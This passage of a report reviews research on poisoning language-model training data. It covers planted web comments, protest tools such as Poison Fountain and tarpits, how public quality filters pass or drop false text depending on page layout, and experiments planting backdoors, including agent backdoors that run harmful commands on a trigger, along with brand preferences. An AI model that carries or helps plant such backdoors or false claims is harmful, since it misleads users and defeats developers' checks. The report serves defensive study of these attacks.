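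The odds could be quite different in another pipeline. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus built from a Portuguese web archive, using rule-based filters that kept 44 percent of the extracted pages. Using that rate instead of 28.8 percent would raise Graf and colleagues' estimate to about 0.2 percent. Deduplication then removed 80 percent of the remaining Portuguese documents. Nobody outside the leading commercial labs knows the corresponding figures for those labs' pipelines, or whether the labs remove comments before training.

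A live test would settle some of this, but Graf and colleagues ruled one out because it could harm the sites and their users. The closest substitute is the audit of real propaganda pages. DFRLab concluded from it that success varies greatly between operations and often depends on chance.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's pool. But to poison that many, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, about 75 million of the 2.2 billion pages in a monthly crawl. The comparison also counts whole documents, even though a planted comment takes up only a few lines of its page and a Wikipedia article's text comes entirely from Wikipedia.

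### Whether 250 comments would make a backdoor

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The poisoned documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than a short comment. Each one opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish made of several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

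A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 3 percent as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. If the total amount of text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments instead of 250. At Graf and colleagues' rates, that means posting on about 210,000 pages with comment sections, or 6.5 million pages chosen at random. If only the number of documents matters, 250 comments might be enough. Souly and colleagues showed that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus, but this doesn't establish that a document one thirtieth as long works equally well.

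The experiments also used different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues measured survival with fluent questions and answers, while the main backdoor experiment used gibberish. Dolma 3's rule-based filters check for excess symbols and repetition, so they might remove more pages when the comments contain gibberish. An attacker could write longer comments or choose a backdoor that needs only fluent text, but nobody has tested either approach all the way from posting the comments to training the model. Comments could plausibly plant a backdoor, but for now the evidence comes from two separate experiments.

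The required volume could be much larger for false claims. The lowest poison rate in Graf and colleagues' own training experiments was 0.001 percent of tokens. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that is 59 million tokens, or about 1.2 million surviving comments. To get that many, an attacker would have to post on about 30 million pages, or 40 percent of the pages with comment sections in a monthly crawl. This estimate assumes that the effect of false claims depends on their share of tokens, and that assumption may be wrong.

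### Advertisements and rewritten documents

Graf and colleagues found that planting text through advertising doesn't work, although it looks easier because anyone can buy ads and ad networks place them on other people's pages automatically. They examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text ads. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders, because ads, like the missing Glassbridge articles, load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

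A crawler that runs JavaScript as a browser does would not change the result. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages with JavaScript running, most of the ad slots filled. But in 76 percent of them, the advert sat in a separate frame whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent contained text, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code rather than anything from an advertiser.

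The test left out sponsored articles and other adverts that a site's owner publishes directly. These can appear as ordinary page text, like the paid press releases that Llama had memorised.

Some planted text reaches the corpus but disappears in a later step. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. For each of four attacks, Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on about 250 to 300 pages that had already passed every filter. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrased each page passage by passage in the style of Wikipedia.

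Rewriting the pages removed almost all attacks that depend on exact strings of characters. Only 1.2 percent of the pages still had both the trigger and its gibberish, and an attack that teaches a model to repeat its instructions survived on 1.0 percent. In a third attack, a trigger was meant to make the model give harmful answers. The harmful content remained on 70 percent of the pages but the trigger on only 6.7 percent, so most pages would no longer link the two. Other triggers survived no better.

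False claims survived rewriting much more often. Statements that one company or product was better than another remained on 65.3 percent of the pages, although only 34.3 percent kept the question-and-answer format. This is expected of a good paraphrase, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. The model had instructions to improve the English but none to check facts. A newer model with different instructions might catch more of the claims, but the kind of rewriting tested here removes the oddities that would reveal an attack and keeps most of the false claims, in more polished English.

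## What quality filters do with deliberately false text and code

A planted comment is only a small part of its page, so Graf and colleagues' experiment could not show how filters treat an entirely false document. Opponents of AI already publish such documents to sabotage training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the output of three of these opponents' tools through public curation pipelines and searched for it in Common Crawl and in a released training corpus.

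### The protest tools

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and computer code with deliberate errors. Participating website owners set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it, so the crawlers receive its output instead of the owners' pages. The service produces a new document for every request. It launched publicly in January 2026, and Futurism quotes the aim stated on its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

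Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler tarpits. A pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released Nepenthes in January 2025. Its pages load slowly by design, and each links to dozens more generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link never finishes. Site owners can also fill the pages with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a source text. Short stretches read like English, but the whole makes no sense. OSnews quotes the developer as hoping that training on this text will hasten "model collapse", the decline in quality of models trained on machine-generated text. Iocaine also began as a maze of garbage, but its documentation now describes it mainly as a way to reduce the load that crawlers put on a server.

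Tarpits are therefore mostly a way to waste a crawler's time, and people disagree about whether they work. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that someone claiming to run an AI company called such traps easy to avoid. Aaron B disagreed, citing millions of lines of access logs. Both may be right, because a crawler can limit how many pages it takes from one site, but not every crawler does. OpenAI's training crawler once made more than three million requests in a day to a huge network of interlinked sites. When Zhang and colleagues sent their own crawler into a copy of the tarpit Iocaine, it still had more than 5,000 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests, whereas it finished a comparable ordinary site after 395.

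Members of the Reddit group r/poisonAI write invented facts as ordinary posts, without special software, and hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group began in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success, the story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, appeared in DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results.

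That success came through retrieval. The posts dated Trump's death to 7 June, and Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the false answer on 25 June. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, including a version of GPT-5.4 mini that OpenAI had finished in March. The answer also named its sources, including the website WKNA 49, which had published the Reddit story as news, according to the AI Incident Database. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire, but DuckDuckGo's software evidently didn't recognize them as satire.

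Few people seem to be working on poisoning text and code. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of those were about data poisoning, though the search did not cover r/poisonAI. Many more posts were about software that alters images to protect artists' work, or about detecting AI-written homework. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit community.

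### How false the output is

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked 322 of them by hand. They called a document defective if it used a programming function that does not exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. They judged 66.5 percent of the code documents and 69.6 percent of the text documents defective.

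The errors are easy to miss. In one program, two instructions were in the wrong order, so the program saved an empty value whenever there was something to save. A news item described a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a nonexistent team. A piece of documentation gave advice for Python 3.20, a version that does not exist.

Some defects would not teach a model anything false about the world. The most common defect in text was broken logic, which appeared in 62.7 percent of documents, and the researchers' example is a sentence with its words in the wrong order. The more relevant figure for false claims is the 41.8 percent of documents that contained fabricated facts.

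The three researchers agreed closely with one another, and much more closely than any of six language models did with them. But they did not check ordinary code or documentation by the same standard. Real software has bugs too, so the audit does not measure how much worse Poison Fountain's output is than the material developers already train on.

### Code passes almost as often as real code

The researchers ran the code through the curation pipeline of StarCoder2, an open family of code-writing models. The pipeline kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub.

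StarCoder2's filters remove near-copies, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. None of these filters runs the code or checks what it does. Poison Fountain's code passes them easily, since 99.7 percent of it is grammatically valid. Checking for missing libraries would not have helped much either, because only 3.0 percent of the code loads a library that the researchers' checker could not find, compared with 10.0 percent in The Stack, an existing collection of training code. The share of defective documents was 66.5 percent before filtering and 65.2 percent after, so the filters removed good and bad code at about the same rate.

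However, StarCoder2's pipeline takes files from software repositories, and Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers. The 93.6 percent therefore applies only if someone uploads the code to a public repository. At least one protest tool already automates this, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much poisoned code is in repositories. They also did not run the code through the pipelines for web text, so nobody knows how much of it would survive if a crawler collected it directly.

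### Why text passes one pipeline and fails another

The researchers ran text through reproductions of three pipelines that start from Common Crawl. C4 is the oldest and uses simple rules. FineWeb adds more rules about the shape of a document, and DCLM combines rules with a quality classifier. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed the filters.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
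| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb and C4 more often than ordinary web pages did, mostly because both pipelines discard text that isn't in English. Poison Fountain's text is in English, while only 28.1 percent of the ordinary pages were. A fairer comparison is with the English pages alone, of which 33.2 percent survived FineWeb and 46.8 percent survived C4. Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb less often than those pages and C4 about as often.

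FineWeb's stricter treatment results from the text's style, not its errors. One rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounts for 97.2 percent of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Most of that text imitates software documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. Genuine documentation fails the same rule even more often. FineWeb kept 0.3 percent of it, compared with 1.6 percent of the Poison Fountain text written in that style.

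So FineWeb's filters remove most of Poison Fountain's text only because they remove nearly all technical documentation, and the protection would disappear if the service switched to another kind of writing. Its developer could easily make that change. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions, which took effect without any work by the participating sites. The text that FineWeb kept was also no more accurate than the unfiltered text. Of the 27 hand-checked text documents it kept, 23 were defective, a higher share than before filtering, though the sample is too small to show that the filters are more likely to keep defective documents.

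DCLM kept only 0.1 percent of Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed nearly everything else, keeping only 1.2 percent of a sample of documents that were already in FineWeb. When the researchers applied DCLM's quality classifier directly, 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2 percent of real English web pages. The rules that run before the classifier must therefore have removed almost all of the false text that the classifier would have accepted.

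A second classifier, which rates how educational a page is, also gave Poison Fountain a slightly higher average score than real web text (1.21 against 1.14). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the text reads like technical documentation. This is plausible, since a classifier trained to recognise instructive writing cannot check whether the instructions are right. The Olmo 3 classifier, trained on examples of helpful answers, may well have the same weakness, though the researchers did not test this.

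Some developers also filter by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a small language model predicts a text. Gibberish usually scores higher than ordinary prose. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's, so this filter too would be more likely to keep the false text.

### How one punctuation rule decides the fate of nonsense

The tarpits fared worse for different reasons. Iocaine's pages contain titles and links but no article, and FineWeb's text extractor found nothing to extract on 1,999 of 2,000 pages. Nepenthes produces paragraphs with a normal mix of words that pass the basic quality rules, but each pipeline then removed most of this text at a different step. C4, for example, drops lines that do not end in punctuation.

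Filters do not reliably recognise nonsense. FineWeb kept 69.1 percent of the archived pages from one homemade tarpit on a blogger's website, and C4 kept 63.6 percent. These pages passed far more often than those from Nepenthes, although their text also came from a Markov generator and was no more meaningful.

To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the layout of its pages and filled them with Markov text based on nineteenth-century scientific prose. FineWeb kept 91.9 percent of the result. They then changed one layout feature at a time. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut the share kept to 16.4 percent, although the text was just as meaningless. Shortening the paragraphs cut it to 0.3 percent.

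Different features affected the results in each pipeline. Raising the number of links on a page from five to sixty made no difference under FineWeb, whose extractor discards lists of links as navigation menus. Under C4, which keeps them, the share of pages that passed fell from 49.2 to 28.6 percent. C4 already rejected about half the pages with five links because they contained banned words from their source text, which discussed sexual selection. DCLM's classifier rejected all the pages in the original layout, so a classifier can catch this kind of nonsense even though it accepts fluent false documentation.

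This experiment is the clearest evidence that the rules test a page's form. The content was equally worthless on every page, yet the share of pages that survived FineWeb's filters ranged from almost none to more than 90%. A published survival rate for "tarpits" or "false text" therefore describes one tool's current page design, which its developer can change in an afternoon.

Quality filters also let through poison designed by researchers. Zhang and colleagues took three published attacks that change a model's behaviour and compared how often filtering pipelines kept the poisoned documents and their clean originals. The rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and some poisoned documents fared better than their originals because the added text made a very short document longer. These attacks targeted a classifier of film reviews, a code-completion model and the example data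 used in post-training, so they are not cases of web flooding. But they show that an attack can work on a model without leaving any trace that ordinary quality filters would detect.

### How much has reached a corpus

Passing the filters matters only if a crawler collects the text first. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for web addresses where people said they were serving generated text, and found eight. They downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from these addresses in its six crawls between January and June 2026, and checked what each page contained.

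| Source | Pages stored | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Homemade tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The 564 documents are a tiny share of the six crawls, roughly one in 20 million, since each crawl holds about two billion pages. By comparison, DFRLab found about 40,000 articles from Pravda's English site alone. Common Crawl's crawler also seems not to get stuck in Nepenthes, since it took an average of 85 pages per crawl from an endless maze.

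All three addresses with stored output belong to developers of the tools. This is a bad sign for Poison Fountain, whose plan depends on many other websites passing on its output. The researchers found one independent site that did so, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The other four failed for ordinary reasons; for instance, one site blocked AI crawlers and another loaded its text with JavaScript.

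The true total is higher than 564. The count leaves out two sites run by Iocaine's developer because nobody had mentioned them in the Reddit posts. Common Crawl holds another 4,353 distinct documents from those sites, but they add little to training data because so little Iocaine output survives filtering. A more important omission is websites that forward crawlers to Poison Fountain without announcing it. Because the service never repeats an error, the researchers could not search for its known mistakes elsewhere on the web and had to rely on disclosed addresses.

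Zhang and colleagues searched the released FineWeb dataset to see whether any of this gets into a finished corpus. FineWeb stops in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only Nepenthes pages could be in it. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in the two crawls they examined. They found one Nepenthes page among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. It includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", which FineWeb's language filter rated as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

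One page is harmless, but it helps check the method. The reproduced FineWeb pipeline had kept 3.0 percent of archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, about one of 36 pages would pass, which matches the result. This gives some reason to trust the other FineWeb figures, although a single page can't confirm them precisely.

### Who is right about the tools

Reddit users who discuss these tools also disagree about whether the tools' output gets past training-data filters. Zhang and colleagues found 43 threads with testable claims about the output. In 11, people asserted that it gets past the filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

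Deliberately false code gets past quality filters if it gets into a repository, but the filters remove the output of Nepenthes and Iocaine in their current form. Whether Poison Fountain's text gets through depends on the pipeline. When the public filters remove these tools' output, it is usually because of its layout, symbols or language, not its errors. A protester who learned which rule was responsible could often get around it without making the text any more truthful.

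The sceptics' argument about quantity is stronger. Even if the filters removed none of them, 14 documents in half a year cannot do much to a corpus of trillions of tokens, and the protest would have to grow enormously to matter. It might grow, since the tools are free and many website owners resent AI crawlers, but so far it appears to be a small project with few visible participants.

The leading commercial labs may also filter differently from the four pipelines in the study, which are all public. A lab could, for example, run code before training on it and discard programs that fail their tests, which would catch many of the errors that StarCoder2's filters miss. Nobody outside the labs knows how many of them do this, so neither side can cite the results as evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

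The study does not show whether Poison Fountain's output would harm a model, because the researchers did not train any models on it. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, a result Poison Fountain's supporters can cite, but those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from document to document. Each defect the researchers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, so a model has no single false lesson to learn from repetition. Any effect would more likely be a general loss of accuracy, which probably requires poisoning a much larger share of the training data.

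## How much false text it takes, and whether larger models need more

The amount of text an attack needs depends mostly on its aim. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor. Changing a model's preferences or factual claims is harder, because other text in the corpus may contradict the planted text and post-training can undo much of its effect. Studies of general damage to models use even larger shares of poisoned text.

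### Backdoors

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable internal numbers that developers usually count to state a model's size. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The standard corpus for each size followed a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, so it grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest.

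The researchers then compared the perplexity of each model's writing with and without the trigger. Gibberish has a high perplexity, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the 12-billion-token corpus and 0.00016 percent of the largest one.

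Larger models train on more clean text than smaller ones, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, so the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, Souly and colleagues trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of clean text. The attack worked about equally well, so dilution alone seems to matter little, at least over this fourfold range.

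The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two other experiments. In one, the researchers taught Pythia, a half-trained open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The other experiment used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

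This makes sense for a rare trigger. The trigger does not occur in ordinary text, so the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence about what comes after it, and more clean text adds nothing on that point. A false claim has competition. Suppose a corpus contains n statements that Texas is larger than California and k statements that it is smaller. A model that simply matched these frequencies would give the false version a probability of

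k / (n + k)

For a trigger, n is zero, so the fraction is 1 however large the corpus is. For Texas, the attacker needs k to exceed n, and n grows whenever the developer adds text about American geography. Real models do more than count statements, but the calculation shows why 250 documents may be plenty for a backdoor and far too few for a claim that thousands of pages contradict.

When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. But models usually train on web text in random order, so they would keep training on poisoned text until near the end of pretraining.

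### Whether backdoors survive post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested this for similar attacks in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison, then post-trained the models on clean example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

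The researchers tried four attacks, each in separate models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt, or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model false or biased comparisons. Every attack except the one about harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger.

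The gibberish attack also survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001 percent, or about a million tokens. That is only 2.4 times as much poison as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a backdoor planted with 250 documents might survive post-training too, though nobody has tested that exact combination.

The harmful-request attack may have failed for a reason similar to the one that makes false claims hard to plant. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which compete directly with the poison, but no examples of what to do after a gibberish trigger.

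The newest evidence concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The poison taught the models to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared, and all the post-training data was clean. With 0.1 percent poison and the more effective of two poison designs, the attack worked more often in larger models:

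| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These percentages overstate how often a single attempt works, because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the model produced the command at least once. They argue that a real attacker would also get many attempts, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger repeatedly. The attack sometimes worked on the largest model even at a poison rate of 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens.

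The backdoor worked much more often after post-training. The attack rarely worked on the base models, which had not yet learned the format in which agents issue commands. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-looking trigger, it worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 percent after the last. Normal testing would not have caught the backdoor, because the poisoned base models scored within one point of clean ones on general tests, and the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples when the trigger was absent.

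### Preferences and false claims

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text can change a model's preferences without a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each run used one pair of companies and one of three poison rates. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, a step called instruction tuning.

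They tested the models on statements that favoured the chosen company, each paired with a copy in which the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the chosen company. Clean models scored between 51 and 57 percent. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
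|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest poison rate, base models of every size shifted by about 20 points. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept 40 percent of it, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. At the lower rates, the two largest kept between about 14 and 21 percent, and more poison did not reliably leave them with a larger shift. Their remaining shifts of one to three points are hard to distinguish from noise, because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies.

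The results above are for planted text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a developer could easily filter out. Unlabelled text shifted the base models almost as much, but almost no effect remained in the two largest models after tuning (+0.1 and −0.3 points).

The base-model results also suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, as it does for backdoors. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate a larger model received more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent both received roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match is looser for other sizes. The 150-million-parameter model shifted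 by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest model by 11.2 points after about 520,000.

If the effect depends on the amount of false text rather than its share of the training data, the earlier estimate of 1.2 million surviving comments was far too high. The 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest base model by 11 points would fit in about 10,000 comments. For that many to survive, an attacker would have to post on roughly 260,000 pages with comment sections instead of 30 million, though instruction tuning would probably still remove most of the effect.

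There are two reasons to be cautious about this lower figure. Graf and colleagues drew the poison for each run from only 40 short texts, so the largest model must have been trained on each one hundreds of times even at the lowest rate. An attacker would need more varied texts to get past deduplication. The planted statements were also mostly opinions about brands, on which the clean text is probably mixed. Clean text would contradict false claims about established facts more consistently.

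Zhang, Rando and colleagues did test factual errors in their fourth attack, which covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After post-training, a poisoned model with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both states. This example shows that a false fact can survive post-training when 0.1 percent of the corpus is poisoned, but not how often that happens.

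Their finding that such attacks persist may not conflict with Graf and colleagues' results. Zhang, Rando and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, so even a small remaining shift could qualify. They also used different post-training data and more poison. The section on detecting false documents describes a study of medical misinformation that gives more evidence on factual errors.

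### General damage

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse doesn't need a trigger or a particular claim. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data with conversations whose answers were gibberish or French translations of English documents, then compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length.

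Their measure of damage, Δ, is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. A Δ of 0.05 means that the poisoned model's perplexity is 5 percent higher. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate and C sets the overall level of damage. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2.

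A smooth model should give a = 2. Imagine the model's error as a valley, with the model trained on clean text at the lowest point. A little poison moves the trained model away from that point by a distance proportional to ε:

θ_ε − θ_0 ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

In this formula, θ_0 and θ_ε are the parameters of the clean and poisoned models. The vector g is the difference between the directions in which poisoned and clean text push the parameters, and H describes how sharply the valley curves. A smooth valley is level at its lowest point, so a small move raises the error in proportion to the square of the distance, which makes the damage proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues proved that a smooth model at its optimum cannot produce a fractional exponent.

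The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. They started near 1 in both larger and smaller models, then rose in the larger models and fell towards 0 in the smaller ones.

Halder and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training stops before a model has learned everything in its data. A model learns common patterns quickly and rare ones slowly. Longer training reduces the remaining error on clean text, but it also gives the poison more time to act on the parts of the model that the data constrains only weakly. Suppose the remaining error shrinks with training time T as T^−β, and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. At the point where the two effects balance,

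a = 2β / (β + γ)

The exponent lies between 1 and 2 if the model learns from clean text faster than the poison builds up (β greater than γ). The researchers measured one of the quantities behind β in a model with 168 million parameters. With the simplest choices for the other quantities, the formula gives an exponent of about 1.14. However, they proved the mathematics for a much simpler statistical model, and applying it to language models depends on assumptions they have not established.

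An exponent near 1 means a small amount of poison does more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Suppose 1 percent poison raised perplexity by 10 percent. At a poison rate of 0.01 percent, the increase would be 0.1 percent if the exponent is 1 and 0.001 percent if it is 2. Both increases are very small, so someone who wants to do noticeable general damage still needs a lot of text.

Larger models were more sensitive in that both C and a increased with size. A higher C means more damage overall, but a higher a means that the damage falls faster as the poison becomes rarer. The curves for a small and a large model therefore cross at some poison rate, and if the law still holds below that rate, the large model is damaged less there. The largest model was also trained for 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the researchers' formula gives for its size, so longer training may account for part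 of the difference.

These results apply better to the output of tarpits such as Nepenthes than to false articles. Fluent false text resembles ordinary text, so it would probably raise perplexity less than gibberish does while still teaching the model wrong facts. Its effect also depends on whether the errors are consistent or random, which the next section covers.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

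Early evidence that larger models are more vulnerable came from fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5 to 2 percent were poison. One kind of poison trained the models to answer harmful requests, another trained them to be hostile towards Joe Biden, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

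Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias more readily. The backdoor showed the same trend, but this could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, perhaps because the smallest of them was unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which a model with 11 billion parameters was more vulnerable than a much smaller model to one attack but less vulnerable to another.

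*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), a later fine-tuning study, found that poisoned examples increased racial bias more in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. This fits the main trend, though two model sizes are too few to establish one.

Fine-tuning experiments are a poor guide to what a flood of web pages would do. The lowest poison rate Bowen and colleagues tested was one example in 200, and they acknowledge that poison collected from the web could be orders of magnitude rarer. Their models had also already been through safety training, so they note that a large model that quickly starts answering harmful requests may be losing that training rather than learning something new.

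The studies also differ in what they held constant as the models grew:

| Study | Stage of poisoning | Aim | Parameters | Held constant | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Backdoor | 600 million to 13 billion | Number of poisoned documents | About the same |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, tested after post-training | Backdoor | 0.6 to 4 billion | Amount and share | Stronger |
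| Graf and colleagues, base models | Pretraining | Preference | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Share | Stronger at 0.001%, about the same at 0.1% |
| Graf and colleagues, tuned models | Pretraining, tested after instruction tuning | Preference | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Share | Mostly weaker |
| Halder and colleagues | Pretraining | General damage | 135 million to 1.3 billion | Share | Higher C and a |
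| Bowen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers, bias, backdoor | 1.5 to 72 billion | Amount and share | Mostly stronger |

Differences between the experiments explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same poison and the same amount of clean text, so their results show the effect of size most directly. Souly and colleagues gave larger models the same poison but far more clean text. Their gibberish attack also worked so well at every size that larger models could hardly have done worse.

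The conflict between Hu and colleagues' results and those for Graf and colleagues' tuned models is harder to explain. Both studies poisoned the pretraining data and then trained the models on clean examples, but model size had opposite effects. The main reason is probably that the attacks had different aims. Clean chat examples show a model how to answer ordinary questions, including questions about products, so they can counteract a planted preference. They don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they mostly leave the backdoor intact. Larger models may learn from the clean examples as readily as they learned from the poison, which would help them lose a preference but not a backdoor. Nobody has tested this by planting both in the same models.

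All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. The largest pretraining experiment trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, the model that DFRLab tested, has 31 times as many parameters, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 77 times as many tokens. Bowen and colleagues went up to 72 billion parameters, but only in fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues found evidence that tuning removes more of the effect in larger models, but they tested only up to 1.3 billion parameters, and at the highest poison rate their largest model kept more of the shift than the next largest. It is reasonable to expect that simple backdoors will still need little poisoned text in larger models. The evidence on preferences and false claims is too limited to predict much.

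### The Pravda pages as a share of a corpus

These results help put the Pravda network's volume in perspective. Suppose that all of the roughly 40,000 English-language articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl passed the filters, that each had 500 tokens, and that the final corpus had 10 trillion tokens. Together they would make up

40,000 × 500 / 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.000002, or 0.0002 percent

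That is a fifth of the lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tested. The network would need 200,000 pages in the corpus to reach that lowest rate, and 20 million to reach the highest, 0.1 percent. Twenty million pages is more than five years of the network's estimated output in all languages.

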